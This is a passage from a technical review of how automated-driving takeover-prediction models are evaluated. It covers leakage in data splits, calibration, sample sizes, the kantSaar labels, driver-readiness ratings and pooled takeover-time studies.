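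The remedy is to split the data into training and test sets before cutting it into windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a study of machine faults, divides each recording into chunks, assigns whole chunks to training or testing, and then cuts windows within each chunk. For driving data, the natural chunk is a whole trip.

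*TEMPEST* (Musgrove, Powers and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that identify drivers from the way they drive, using four trips by each of ten people. With a random split, every model was more than 99 percent accurate. When the models were trained on three trips and tested on the fourth, accuracy fell to between 17 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the trip. The drop is probably smaller for takeover models, because details that stay constant during a trip are especially useful for identifying a driver. But a model that can recognise a trip can still learn which labels went with it.

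*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) reports a smaller gap for classifying fitness exercises with wearable sensors. Random splits raised the scores of the better models by about 10 percent compared with testing on new people, and by 16 percent when the windows overlapped.

Splitting the data by driver tests whether a model works for new people. BATON's main test uses 20 drivers who appear nowhere in the training data. Deo and Trivedi split their data by trip, and three of their six test drivers also appeared in the data they used to build the model, so their test mixes new people with familiar ones.

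Splitting the data by vehicle matters because cars differ in their pedals, cameras and data signals, and a model can mistake these differences for the driver's habits. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for identifying driving styles, compares different drivers in the same model of car and the same driver in different cars. It also measures how easily the vehicle can be identified from the features a model has learned. In BATON, almost every driver has their own car, so testing on new drivers nearly always means testing on new cars too.

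In a split by time, the model is trained on a driver's earlier trips and tested on later ones. In BATON, boosted trees that predicted engagements reached an AUPRC of 0.45 on later trips by known drivers, 0.36 on new vehicle models and 0.24 on new drivers. Part of the difference may come from how common engagements are in each test set, but the low score on new drivers suggests that the model depends heavily on having earlier trips from the same driver.

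Splitting the data by place keeps whole junctions, roads or cities out of training. Otherwise, a model can memorise that a particular junction is usually unsuitable for a handover without learning why. BATON has no official split of this kind, although new places are one of the most common sources of distribution shift.

A good test set also becomes less reliable if researchers keep adjusting the model after seeing its test score. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study, one engineer blamed leakage on constantly re-splitting the data, which left no valid data for testing. Another had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random.

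### Inputs that give away the answer

Leakage can also enter through a model's inputs, even if the split is sound, for example when an input encodes the label. BATON takes its labels from two signals in the car's data network that show whether the automation is steering or controlling the speed. A model could infer the label from these signals, so Wang and colleagues withhold them, along with two other signals from inside the automation.

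The kantSaar labels have a subtler version of this problem. The project assumed that a handover is possible when the car is standing still, moving at a constant speed or driving straight ahead, and not possible when it is accelerating, braking or turning. The model's inputs include speed, acceleration and steering angle. These are legitimate inputs, since a car on the road would have them too, but they let the model score well just by learning the project's assumption. Rykova and colleagues found that signals describing the car's motion mattered most to their random forest and took this as confirmation. I don't think it confirms much, because those signals would matter just as much if the assumption were wrong.

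In the other form of leakage, the inputs show that the driver is already acting. A driver usually takes over by braking or steering, and the automation switches off a moment later. A window of data that ends just before the switch may therefore show the driver's foot on the brake, and the model detects a takeover that has already begun. This could help the car smooth the transfer, but it comes too late to help decide whether to request one. When Wang and colleagues hid the driver's actions, their takeover scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

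Setting a cut-off time prevents much of this. Pakdamanian and colleagues used only data from the ten seconds before each takeover request. They also left out the type of alarm, because that information would not yet be available when a car made the prediction.

### Calibration, false alarms and warning time

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. About 99 percent of the takeovers it gives a 0.99 probability of going well should do so. If only 95 percent do, then with the penalties of 50 and 1 used earlier, the expected penalty is 2.5 for each transfer and 0.95 for withholding control. The model would keep transferring control when it should wait.

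AUPRC does not measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate, because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Halving every probability would leave the AUPRC unchanged, but none would then reach the 0.980 threshold. Researchers can check calibration by grouping similar predictions and comparing the probabilities in each group with how often the event occurred. If a model is consistently overconfident, they can correct its probabilities using separate data.

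Rebalancing the training data can worsen calibration. Pakdamanian and colleagues used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rarer classes by blending real ones. This helps a model learn from rare cases but makes them look more common than they are. Researchers should split the data before creating the artificial examples and add them only to the training set, because otherwise some of them will be blends of test cases.

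Checking calibration near a strict threshold takes a lot of data. If 490 of 500 takeovers go well, the observed rate is 98 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 96.4 and 98.9 percent. The threshold falls within that range, so 500 takeovers are too few to show whether the car should wait or transfer control.

For models that predict transfers, *false alarms per hour* are easier to interpret than a percentage. A false alarm is a predicted takeover that doesn't happen. A model that makes a judgement every half second makes 7,200 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean 72 wrong judgements an hour. Wang and colleagues count false alarms in three-second blocks, so one false alarm an hour means one in 1,200 blocks. They set the threshold to allow a fixed number of false alarms and then count how many takeovers the model correctly predicts.

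The *warning lead time* is the time between the first correct warning and the event. Its average covers only the events that the model catches, so a model that catches only a few easy events can have a long average lead time if it catches them early. Models in BATON's main test predict three seconds ahead, which limits the lead time to less than half the usual time budget in experiments.

### How many takeovers are enough

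Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the takeovers its model approves go badly. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent takeovers would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the manufacturer needs about 3,000 takeovers without a single failure. If one fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

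Most studies are far smaller. Liang and colleagues analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, and *Determining Key Parameters with Data-Assisted Analysis of Conditionally Automated Driving* used 216. BATON's main test set contains 217 takeovers. Even if none of those had gone badly, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 70.

DeepTake's data came from 17 drivers who each experienced 45 alarms or unannounced hazards, 765 events in all. The dataset looks much larger because the researchers counted 2,560 sensor readings for each event, which gave about 2 million observations. Two fifths of the events were deliberate false alarms.

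Cutting recordings into more windows adds test cases faster than it adds information. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied recordings from motion sensors and found that overlapping the windows by 75 percent nearly quadrupled the number of test cases but less than doubled the information in them. They also simulated comparisons between two equally good models. When they treated the windows as independent, 72 percent of the comparisons wrongly showed one model to be better for new people, instead of the intended 5 percent.

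Repeated takeovers by the same person are not independent either. A standard correction is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of takeovers per driver and r is the correlation between one driver's results. With 45 takeovers per driver and a correlation of only 0.1, DeepTake's 765 events would be worth about 142 independent ones.

Driving on real roads could supply enough takeovers. BATON's benchmark data contain 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of driving. At that rate, collecting 3,000 would take about 270 hours, which is little for a manufacturer with thousands of cars. Someone would still have to judge how each takeover went. The drivers also chose when to make most of these takeovers, so the data cannot show how often takeovers go wrong when a model chooses the moment.

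## City traffic and driver recordings labelled by people

People can label a recording even if nobody took over control during it. They watch it and judge whether the driver seemed ready or the traffic seemed manageable, and a model learns to reproduce their judgments. This method also covers situations too dangerous to test with a real driver. The German kantSaar project used it on city traffic, and Deo and Trivedi used it on drivers.

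### What kantSaar set out to build

kantSaar ran from 2018 to 2020 in the German state of Saarland, where traffic engineers at htw saar, a university of applied sciences, worked with a neuroscience group. Its aims, according to htw saar's *kantSaar (2018-2020)*, included a database of drivers' mental states and the traffic around them, and an anonymous map of those states across the city.

In *Architecture, Data Structure and Data Preparation* (2020), Golanov, Metzner and colleagues planned a system to rate how well a given time and place suited a handover, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. It would base the rating on the driver's state, the car's own sensors, other road users and the weather.

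The system's requirements came from short stories about future drives. In one, a manager prepares for a meeting while her car drives, and the car returns control to her 300 metres before a confusing construction site. At 50 km/h, that gives her about 22 seconds. In another, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane in dense evening traffic. Although the driver is tired, the car hands over to him because the situation is too complex for the automation. Dense traffic can therefore be a reason both for and against handing over to the driver, and a rating of the moment alone is not enough to decide which matters more.

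### Combining the data in the cloud

Otte and colleagues sent all their data to a cloud service, because no single car or roadside station receives every message about a junction. The test car supplied its speed, steering, braking and position. Roadside stations supplied traffic-light phases and the cars and pedestrians that their cameras had detected. The cloud service also received data from a weather service and from sensors monitoring the driver.

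The service then had to remove duplicates, because a camera and a radio message may both report the same car. It treated two records as one object if their position, direction, speed and type differed by less than set thresholds. It can count the same pedestrian twice if the thresholds are too small, or merge two people walking side by side if they are too large.

Missing data are harder to handle. Golanov and colleagues gave each reading an expiry time, which is very short for acceleration and several minutes for weather. If a reading stays valid for two update intervals, one lost message leaves no gap. But when no radio messages arrive, the system cannot tell an empty road from a broken receiver.

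The service was designed to work offline. An operator chose a car and a time, and the software reconstructed the scene. The researchers wanted to use these scenes to learn which kinds of situation suit a handover, so that cars could later apply the lessons without the cloud. In twelve months of test drives in Saarbrücken and Merzig, they built about 6,000 situations from 2 million camera detections, 3.8 million radio messages from vehicles and 600,000 extracts of the test car's sensor data.

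Otte and colleagues also collected 2,500 records of the driver's state, too few to cover half of the situations even if each came from a different one. The planned sensors measured heart rate, facial temperature, skin conductance and brain activity. Drivers could also rate themselves on two five-point scales, from happy to unhappy and from excited to calm. In the paper's example, the driver chose 2 and 3, which Otte and colleagues interpreted as not very stressful.

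From such data they drew a stress map of the test route, coloured from relaxed to stressful. They describe the colour scheme as an example and leave the exact interpretation for later. A more basic limit for judging takeovers is that the driver was already driving. A junction that is easy for someone who has been steering for ten minutes may be hard for someone who has just looked up from an email.

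### Labelling two hours of driving

For the 2023 evaluation, Rykova and colleagues used 7,854 snapshots, taken once per second and covering about 2 hours and 11 minutes of driving. People had labelled each one from video as suitable or unsuitable for a hypothetical handover. At least two people checked the labels, but the paper gives no figure for how often they agreed.

The labels largely follow the project's rules about the car's own motion, but these rules can conflict. Taking a bend at constant speed is suitable for a handover under one rule and unsuitable under another, and the researchers do not explain which rule takes priority.

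The rules also depend only on the current situation. A car waiting at a red light counts as suitable for a handover until the light turns green and the car moves off. A driver who takes over one second before that will be crossing the junction before she has had time to check her mirrors. The project's roadside data included the traffic-light phases, but the models trained on the labels did not receive them.

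Those models used fifteen signals from the car, including speed, acceleration, steering angle, pedal force and the turn signal. Rykova and colleagues tried several kinds of model, and their average accuracy before tuning ranged from 65.7 to 81.4 percent. The random forest scored highest, but it classified so many unsuitable moments as suitable that they also tuned a *multilayer perceptron*. This is a simple neural network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a curved function.

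The paper gives the random forest's error count for unsuitable moments. The other counts in the table are estimates based on the published percentages, assuming both models were tested on the same 30 percent of the snapshots.

| | Random forest | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Specificity | 67.0% | 77.8% |
| Unsuitable moments called suitable | 316 of 956 | about 212 of 956 |
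| Suitable moments called unsuitable | about 112 of 1,400 | about 252 of 1,400 |

The perceptron is preferable because it makes fewer dangerous mistakes, although it makes more mistakes in total. But about one in six of the moments it classifies as suitable is actually unsuitable, and Rykova and colleagues consider its specificity too low for reliable use.

With the penalties used earlier, 50 for a false positive and 1 for needlessly withholding a handover, both models do worse than a rule that never allows one. On the estimated counts, the random forest's penalty would be about 15,900 and the perceptron's about 10,900, compared with 1,400 for the rule. The perceptron beats the rule only if a false positive is less than about 5.4 times as bad as needless withholding. A car approaching road it cannot handle has to hand over control, but for routine transfers these models would do more harm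 than good.

A stricter threshold might help both models. For example, a random forest can require 80 percent of its trees to agree before it approves a moment, instead of a simple majority. The paper gives only one result for each tuned model, so it does not show which would approve more of the suitable moments at the same specificity. Rather than a stricter threshold, the researchers suggest balancing the two labels in the training data and weighting the inputs.

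These scores may also be too high, because the random split can put near-identical neighbouring snapshots on both sides. Rykova and colleagues do not report the simple check of applying the labelling rules directly to the car's acceleration and steering. If that also matched about 80 percent of the labels, training a model would have added nothing.

### Scoring the danger from other road users

A car can be driving steadily in a straight line while a pedestrian walks into its path, so Rykova and colleagues scored the surrounding traffic separately. Their data included 13,384 cars and 4,646 pedestrians within 100 metres of the test car, with each car or pedestrian counted again in every snapshot where it appeared.

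The researchers first used clustering, which groups similar objects without labels, to look for natural levels of danger. Groups based on position and speed mostly reflected each object's direction, not its danger. Groups based on timing were too coarse. They then wrote the rules by hand, so the final traffic score does not come from a learned model.

The rules depend on the *time to intersection*, the time an object needs to reach the point where its path crosses the test car's path. An object is more dangerous when this time is close to the test car's own time to the same point, because both would arrive together, and when both times are short. The rules ignore times above 20 seconds. They also give the highest danger level to anything less than 7.5 metres away within a 90-degree zone in front of the car.

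Each object gets a danger score from 0 to 5, and the situation score is the sum of the squares:

situation score = d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²

One situation that Otte and colleagues recorded contains seven cars and seven pedestrians, but only two of them are on paths that cross the test car's. A pedestrian will reach the first crossing point in 1.6 seconds and the test car in 1.3. Another car will reach the second in 3.7 seconds and the test car in 3.1. If the pedestrian gets a 5, the other car a 4 and everyone else 0, the situation scores 25 + 16 = 41. The table compares this with three invented scenes.

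| Scene | Danger scores | Plain sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded junction | 5, 4 | 9 | 41 |
| One pedestrian in critical danger | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Four cars of minor concern | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Seven cars of minor concern | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 28 |

With a plain sum, four cars of minor concern would outweigh a pedestrian about to be hit. Squaring the values before adding them makes the pedestrian outweigh those four cars, though seven such cars would still outweigh the pedestrian. Squaring also magnifies errors in the data. If the cloud service had failed to merge two records of the pedestrian at the recorded junction, the score would have jumped from 41 to 66.

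The score also misses some possible hazards. A car ahead in the same lane travels parallel to the test car, so their paths do not cross, and it seems not to affect the score until it is within 7.5 metres. At 50 km/h, the test car covers that distance in about half a second. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no crossing time either, because she has not started to walk.

At the recorded junction, the test car will pass the pedestrian's path in 1.3 seconds, before almost any driver could respond to a takeover request. By the time the driver has control, different road users will matter. A useful score would therefore also have to predict the traffic several seconds later, which Rykova and colleagues leave to future research.

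### Putting the two tests together

kantSaar's cascade applies the vehicle-state test first. If that test allows a handover, the traffic score shows how demanding the situation is, and a high score rules out an immediate handover. Rykova and colleagues did not set the score at which this happens. They report results for the vehicle-state models but none for the cascade as a whole, and they did not check whether high traffic scores go with worse takeovers.

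The traffic test could have overruled the vehicle-state test, which used only the car's motion, in 552 of the 7,854 snapshots, or about 7 percent. Data on other road users came only from certain junctions and covered 1,868 snapshots, and in 1,316 of those every object scored 0.

The order of the tests further reduces the traffic score's influence. The labelling rules treat a car at a junction as unsuitable, but only junctions have traffic data, so the first test should already reject many of the moments that the traffic score, applied second, can judge. The score would matter mainly while the car is approaching a junction or waiting at a red light.

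The largest gap in the 2023 models is that they contain no driver data. The project planned to measure attention and stress and had some records of both by 2021, but Rykova and colleagues write that these data were not yet available for the models. The cascade would give the same answer for an attentive driver and a sleeping one, so it estimates part of the situation's complexity rather than transfer suitability. All the drives also took place in warm, dry daylight, so the training data included none of the fog or evening traffic in the project's own stories.

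### Rating the driver instead of the traffic

Deo and Trivedi's Tesla recordings cover the other half of the problem, the driver. They show 11 drivers and total 2 hours and 10 minutes, almost exactly as much as kantSaar's. The drivers were supposed to supervise the car. Some watched the road, while others chatted, drank or used a phone.

The raters scored readiness from 1 to 5 and could replay each two-second segment and change its score. To prevent fatigue, they rated at most 25 clips in a session. The researchers discarded the first two clips, which were there to remind the rater what attentive and distracted drivers look like.

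All five raters scored 20 of the 260 clips. Deo and Trivedi used these clips to correct for differences in how strict the raters were, replacing each score with the typical score at the same rank among all the raters. For example, a 3 near the top of one rater's range became a score near the top of the combined range. On these clips, the correction raised the reliability of a single rating from 0.42 to the 0.58 given earlier.

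Only two raters scored each of the other 240 clips, which makes those labels less reliable. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For the clips with two raters, r was 0.63 after rescaling, which gives a reliability of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the clips with five raters. Most of the training labels came from the clips with two raters and were therefore less reliable.

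The model starts with networks that extract measurements from each frame: which of nine zones the driver is looking at, what each hand is doing and holding, and the positions of the upper body. Infrared sensors add the distance from the foot to each pedal. An *LSTM*, a recurrent network designed to hold information over many readings, then processes the last two seconds. For each of the 60 frames it produces a readiness score r and a weight w, and combines them:

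readiness = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆₀r₆₀

The weights add up to 1 and let a brief glance at a phone count for more than its share of the two seconds, as it probably would for a human rater. The table shows how far the model's scores were from the raters' average on clips from separate trips.

| Data given to the model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Feet | 1.00 |
| Posture | 0.82 |
| Gaze | 0.58 |
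| Hands | 0.57 |
| Gaze and hands | 0.46 |
| Gaze, hands, posture and feet | 0.45 |

Almost all of the model's accuracy comes from the driver's gaze and hands, and using both reduces the errors of using either alone. In one clip, the driver watches the road while holding a bottle. The model using only gaze rated his readiness too high, the one using only hands rated it too low, and the combined model came close to the human raters' score.

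The hand data may have predicted the raters' scores well partly because of what the raters could see. They watched the posture and foot cameras, not the close-up of the face, so they would have noticed a phone in the hand more easily than a quick eye movement. A model trained on their scores learns which signs they could see as well as which signs matter.

Two seconds of data may also be too short to distinguish a driver who has watched the road for ten minutes from one who has just looked up from a film, although only the first knows what the surrounding cars have been doing. Because the Tesla's drivers were meant to supervise, the recordings may contain few people as absorbed in other activities as a Level 3 driver is allowed to be.

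*Safe Control Transitions* (Greer, Deo and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, predicts takeover time as well as the readiness score. Unlike a readiness rating, a predicted takeover time can be checked against a measured value.

### How instructions change the labels

Written criteria can make ratings more consistent, but they can also build in a study's result. In *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi (2024) asked two people to rate drivers' readiness in 15 clips of about 12 seconds each. The criteria defined all five levels of readiness by the driver's head pose and eye direction. The model then received both as inputs, so they were almost certain to be useful for predicting the ratings.

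Its average error was 0.36 points, lower than Deo and Trivedi's, but the two are not comparable because the recordings and criteria differ. Because there are only three minutes of video, the error also depends heavily on how the researchers divide the data. It was 0.36 with four divisions and 0.54 with five.

The same study shows that labels can depend on how a recording was made. The drivers in the clips had been told to look at particular places, and some stared at a mirror for a long time. The raters took this as a sign of low readiness, so the model's data linked looking at the side mirrors to being unready. In Deo and Trivedi's recordings, where drivers chose when to glance at the mirrors, looking at them was linked to being ready. A model trained on the staged clips could rate a driver as less ready because she checked her mirrors before taking over.

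The moment a label refers to also matters. For Driver-Net, Rezaei and Azarmi asked two experts to judge whether 30 simulator drivers were ready at the end of each clip, about two seconds after a takeover request. In cross-validation, which tests a model on each part of the data in turn, the model matched these labels 95 percent of the time, while always answering "not ready" would have scored about 60 percent. The researchers do not describe keeping all of each driver's clips in either the training data or the test data, so the model may have been tested on drivers it had already seen.

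Driver-Net uses the last 1.6 seconds of video, all recorded after the takeover request, to judge whether the driver has begun to respond. A car could use that judgement to decide whether to release the controls, but not whether to send the request.

### What human labels can and cannot establish

When several raters independently give similar scores, they are responding to something visible in the recording. Scores like these are enough to train a camera system to detect a phone in the driver's hand or eyes turned away from the road. But agreement between raters does not show that their scores predict a safe takeover, and raters cannot see when a driver with open eyes and both hands on the wheel is thinking about something else.

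Some evidence links judgements of readiness to performance. Kazemi and colleagues cite a simulator study by Kim and colleagues in which drivers with higher subjective readiness took over faster and controlled the car better. This correlation supports using readiness as one input, but it does not show how many drivers rated as ready would still have failed.

Researchers could measure that by recording the seconds before real takeover requests and asking people to rate them without seeing what happened next. If one in fifty of the takeovers with the highest ratings went badly, even a model that copied the raters perfectly would succeed only 98 percent of the time on those moments, just short of the threshold calculated earlier.

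The raters would also need to see the cabin and the road together and know how many seconds the driver had. They could then at least judge whether the driver could take over in time. A model cannot learn how the driver's state and the traffic interact from either kantSaar's labels or Deo and Trivedi's. Combining the two finished models would not solve this, because nobody has labelled the combinations of driver state and traffic.

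## Takeover times pooled from many experiments, and requests timed by prediction

Takeover times can be measured without human raters, but a single experiment usually tests only a few dozen drivers in a handful of situations. Researchers have therefore pooled results from many experiments to find out what makes drivers take over faster or slower, and have trained models on the pooled data. If a car could predict how long its driver will need to take over, it could send the request early enough.

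### What makes drivers slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. It used the average takeover time for each condition in each experiment, for example drivers reading on a tablet with a 7-second time budget. The 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

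Average takeover times from different experiments are hard to compare because laboratories use different simulators, participants and instructions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table shows how much each change in conditions lengthened or shortened the average takeover time.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
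| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each rest on five or fewer experiments.

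Takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability, which explains the effect of the time budget. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they act. A very short takeover time can mean that the driver had to brake or swerve at once, so Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

The average takeover times are probably too short for a driver who gets her first request in months. Most of the experiments tested the same people in several conditions, and practice makes drivers faster. Some drivers never reacted, and the published averages leave them out.

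Zhang and colleagues also fitted all 520 averages with a model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover with an audible request, a visual task, free hands and no traffic to consider. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, adding 0.56 seconds. When there is little urgency, the predicted time is 3.43 seconds, and holding a device adds 0.89 seconds.

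Drivers in real cars may respond faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the pooled experiments. They attribute the gap to the difference between cars and simulators, but differences in the drivers and in the urgency of the situations could also explain part of it.

### An equation for one kind of emergency

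Averages hide the differences between drivers. Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, worked with individual times instead, from 753 takeovers by 203 people in six simulator experiments. In all of them, an obstacle blocked the car's lane on a motorway. His equation for the takeover time in seconds is

takeover time = 2.07 + 0.329 × time budget − 0.147 × (lane − 1.94)² − 0.006 × (traffic − 15.7)² − 0.571 × ln(takeover number) + 0.000212 × (age − 46.2)²

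Lanes are numbered from 1 on the right to 3 on the left, and traffic density is measured in vehicles per kilometre. The takeover number is 1 for a driver's first takeover, 2 for the second and so on. Each extra second of time budget adds about a third of a second to the takeover time.

For a 46-year-old with no practice, in the middle lane of an empty motorway and with a time budget of 7 seconds, the equation gives a takeover time of 2.9 seconds. With about 16 vehicles per kilometre, the time rises to 4.4 seconds, but it falls to 3.5 seconds by the driver's fifth takeover in such traffic.

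The predicted time gets shorter again in traffic heavier than that. Gold suggests that drivers take longest in medium traffic because they have to work out whether they can change lanes. In dense traffic they can often only brake, so they decide faster but aren't necessarily safer.

The equation does not include what the driver was doing before the request, because the tasks in these experiments had no significant effect on takeover time. This seems to contradict the large effect of handheld devices in the pooled data. One explanation Gold considers is that the amount of practice differed between the tasks, which could have hidden their effect.

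The equation's *root-mean-square error* is 0.81 seconds. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more than they would in a plain average. The figure measures how well the equation fits the 753 takeovers used to build it, not how well it predicts new ones.

*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2017) tests its models on 729 takeovers from five other simulator experiments. According to Gold's thesis, the predicted average takeover times were off by 0.13 to 0.67 seconds. In one group, drivers on an empty road took 2.54 seconds on average instead of the predicted 1.95. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because a car relying on them could request a takeover too late.

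Predicting a group's average is also easier than predicting one driver's time. When Gold gave each driver a personal offset in an earlier version of the equation, the error on the original data fell from 0.87 to 0.70 seconds. A car would need to record several takeovers by the same driver to estimate such an offset.

### Boosted trees on 519 conditions

Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained boosted trees on the average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues had collected. They left out the 19.79-second case, leaving 519 conditions. Each condition had up to 18 variables describing the drivers, their task, the request, the traffic and the simulator. About 10 percent of the values were missing.

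The researchers tested the model by cross-validation, dividing the conditions into ten parts at random, and repeated this 100 times with different divisions. They chose the variables by adding one at a time, starting with the most important, until the error stopped falling.

| Variables in the model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.119 s |
| + time budget | 0.965 s |
| + average age of the drivers | 0.851 s |
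| + handheld device | 0.828 s |
| + visual signal in the request | 0.826 s |
| + quality of the simulator | 0.808 s |
| + other road users to consider | 0.806 s |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the first three variables, and the last four together lower it by less than 0.05 seconds. Linear regression, which adds up a fixed effect for each variable, had an error of 0.887 seconds, and a random forest had 0.958. Always guessing the mean of the 519 averages would give an error of about 1.24 seconds, judging by their spread, so linear regression achieves about four-fifths of the boosted trees' improvement over guessing.

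Ayoub and colleagues ranked the variables by their Shapley values. A variable's Shapley value for a prediction is how much the prediction changes when that variable is added, averaged over every order in which the variables can be added one by one. The values for all the variables add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

For one condition, for example, the model predicted a takeover time of 0.97 seconds, compared with an average prediction of 2.72 seconds and a measured time of 0.89 seconds. High urgency, a time budget of 3.48 seconds, free hands and the absence of other traffic all lowered the prediction, while the drivers' average age of 41 raised it.

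The ranking describes how the model uses its inputs, not what causes slow takeovers. Urgency and time budget also overlap, since a budget of 8 seconds or less usually counts as high urgency in the data. The importance each receives therefore depends partly on how the model divides it between them.

### Why the error would be larger in a car

The results for age in Ayoub and colleagues' model suggest a problem. Takeover time rises until an average age of 45 and then falls, so middle-aged drivers are the slowest, whereas in Gold's equation they are the fastest. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age when they compared age groups within the same experiments, even though some of these compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

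Age may instead help the model identify which experiment a condition came from. Universities often test students in simple simulators, while companies with better simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers. An average age such as 40.9 years can also be nearly unique to one experiment.

Identifying the experiment that a takeover time came from would help a great deal in predicting it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, about 78 percent of the variation in takeover time that the listed factors did not explain lay between experiments rather than within them. Some laboratories produce longer takeover times than others, perhaps because of their instructions or the loudness of their alarms.

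Random cross-validation allows a model to use this information. The experiments supplied about four conditions each, and Ayoub and colleagues do not mention keeping conditions from the same experiment together. If a test condition comes from an experiment with three other conditions, the chance that at least one of them is in the training data is about 99.9 percent. Boosted trees can isolate a narrow range of ages more easily than linear regression can, so some of their advantage may come from this leakage. Testing the models on experiments left entirely out of the training data would show how much.

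The choice of variables probably also makes the error look slightly smaller, because the researchers chose the variables using the same cross-validation scores they reported.

The error also depends heavily on the slow cases. It was 0.267 seconds for conditions with an average takeover time of up to 2 seconds, 0.473 for those up to 4 seconds, and 0.806 for all conditions. If the same model produced these figures, its error on the 66 conditions slower than 4 seconds was about 1.9 seconds. The smaller figures are little help in choosing a time budget, because it isn't known beforehand whether a driver will be fast.

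Even a perfect prediction of the condition's average would not give the time of the person in the seat. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues described earlier, young drivers in dense traffic had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the model's error for the average and the driver's deviation from it are independent, the error for one driver is

√(0.806² + 1.17²) ≈ 1.42 seconds

Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose the model as a baseline that a car could adapt to its own driver. The pooled data do give some help in estimating how much takeover times vary. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a condition's average takeover time and its standard deviation, so a slower predicted average should come with a wider predicted spread. They warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, because crashes depend on rare extremes such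 as a sleeping driver.

The errors in seconds are a better guide to this model than its other scores, which seem inconsistent. The paper reports a correlation of 0.883 between predicted and measured times, which would normally mean that the model explains about 78 percent of the variation. But the model's adjusted R-squared, a measure of explained variation that penalises extra variables, is only 0.573.

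### How much time to add

A time budget has to include a buffer on top of the predicted takeover time. To find a suitable buffer, Liang and colleagues looked at 11 experiments whose researchers had recommended time budgets, which ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Ten of the experiments also reported takeover times, and subtracting these from the recommended budgets leaves an average buffer of 6.0 seconds.

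This average is less reliable than it looks. One experiment, with a recommended budget of 15 seconds, raises it from 5.3 to 6.0 seconds. Also, in 8 of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. For example, researchers who compare 4 seconds with 7 and recommend 7 have not shown that 9 would be worse.

The recommendations also depend on the researchers' goals and the car's speed. One experiment tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and led to a recommendation of 10 seconds, as a compromise between safety and efficiency. In another, 7 seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

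Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline, partly because drivers become less attentive. They draw this as a curve without numbers, and say that measuring it would require experiments with budgets from very short to excessively long.

The buffer also has to cover prediction errors. Suppose a car adds 5 seconds to the predicted takeover time, and the prediction is typically off by 1.4 seconds for one driver. A driver who takes 2.8 seconds longer than predicted, twice the typical error, has 2.2 seconds left to manoeuvre.

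### Letting a prediction set the time budget

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, published in November 2025, reports a simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over nine times. The car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and always sent the takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a crash. The experiment combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a task in which participants tracked the position of a blue box. In the harder versions, they had to remember where the box had been one or two steps earlier.

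After each takeover, participants rated how risky it felt and how satisfied they were with their driving. They also said how many seconds more or less they would have liked, from 10 fewer to 10 more. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. The researchers summarised the preferences of faster and slower groups as

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

A driver who took 2 seconds to respond would therefore want a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who took 5 seconds would want about 10.4.

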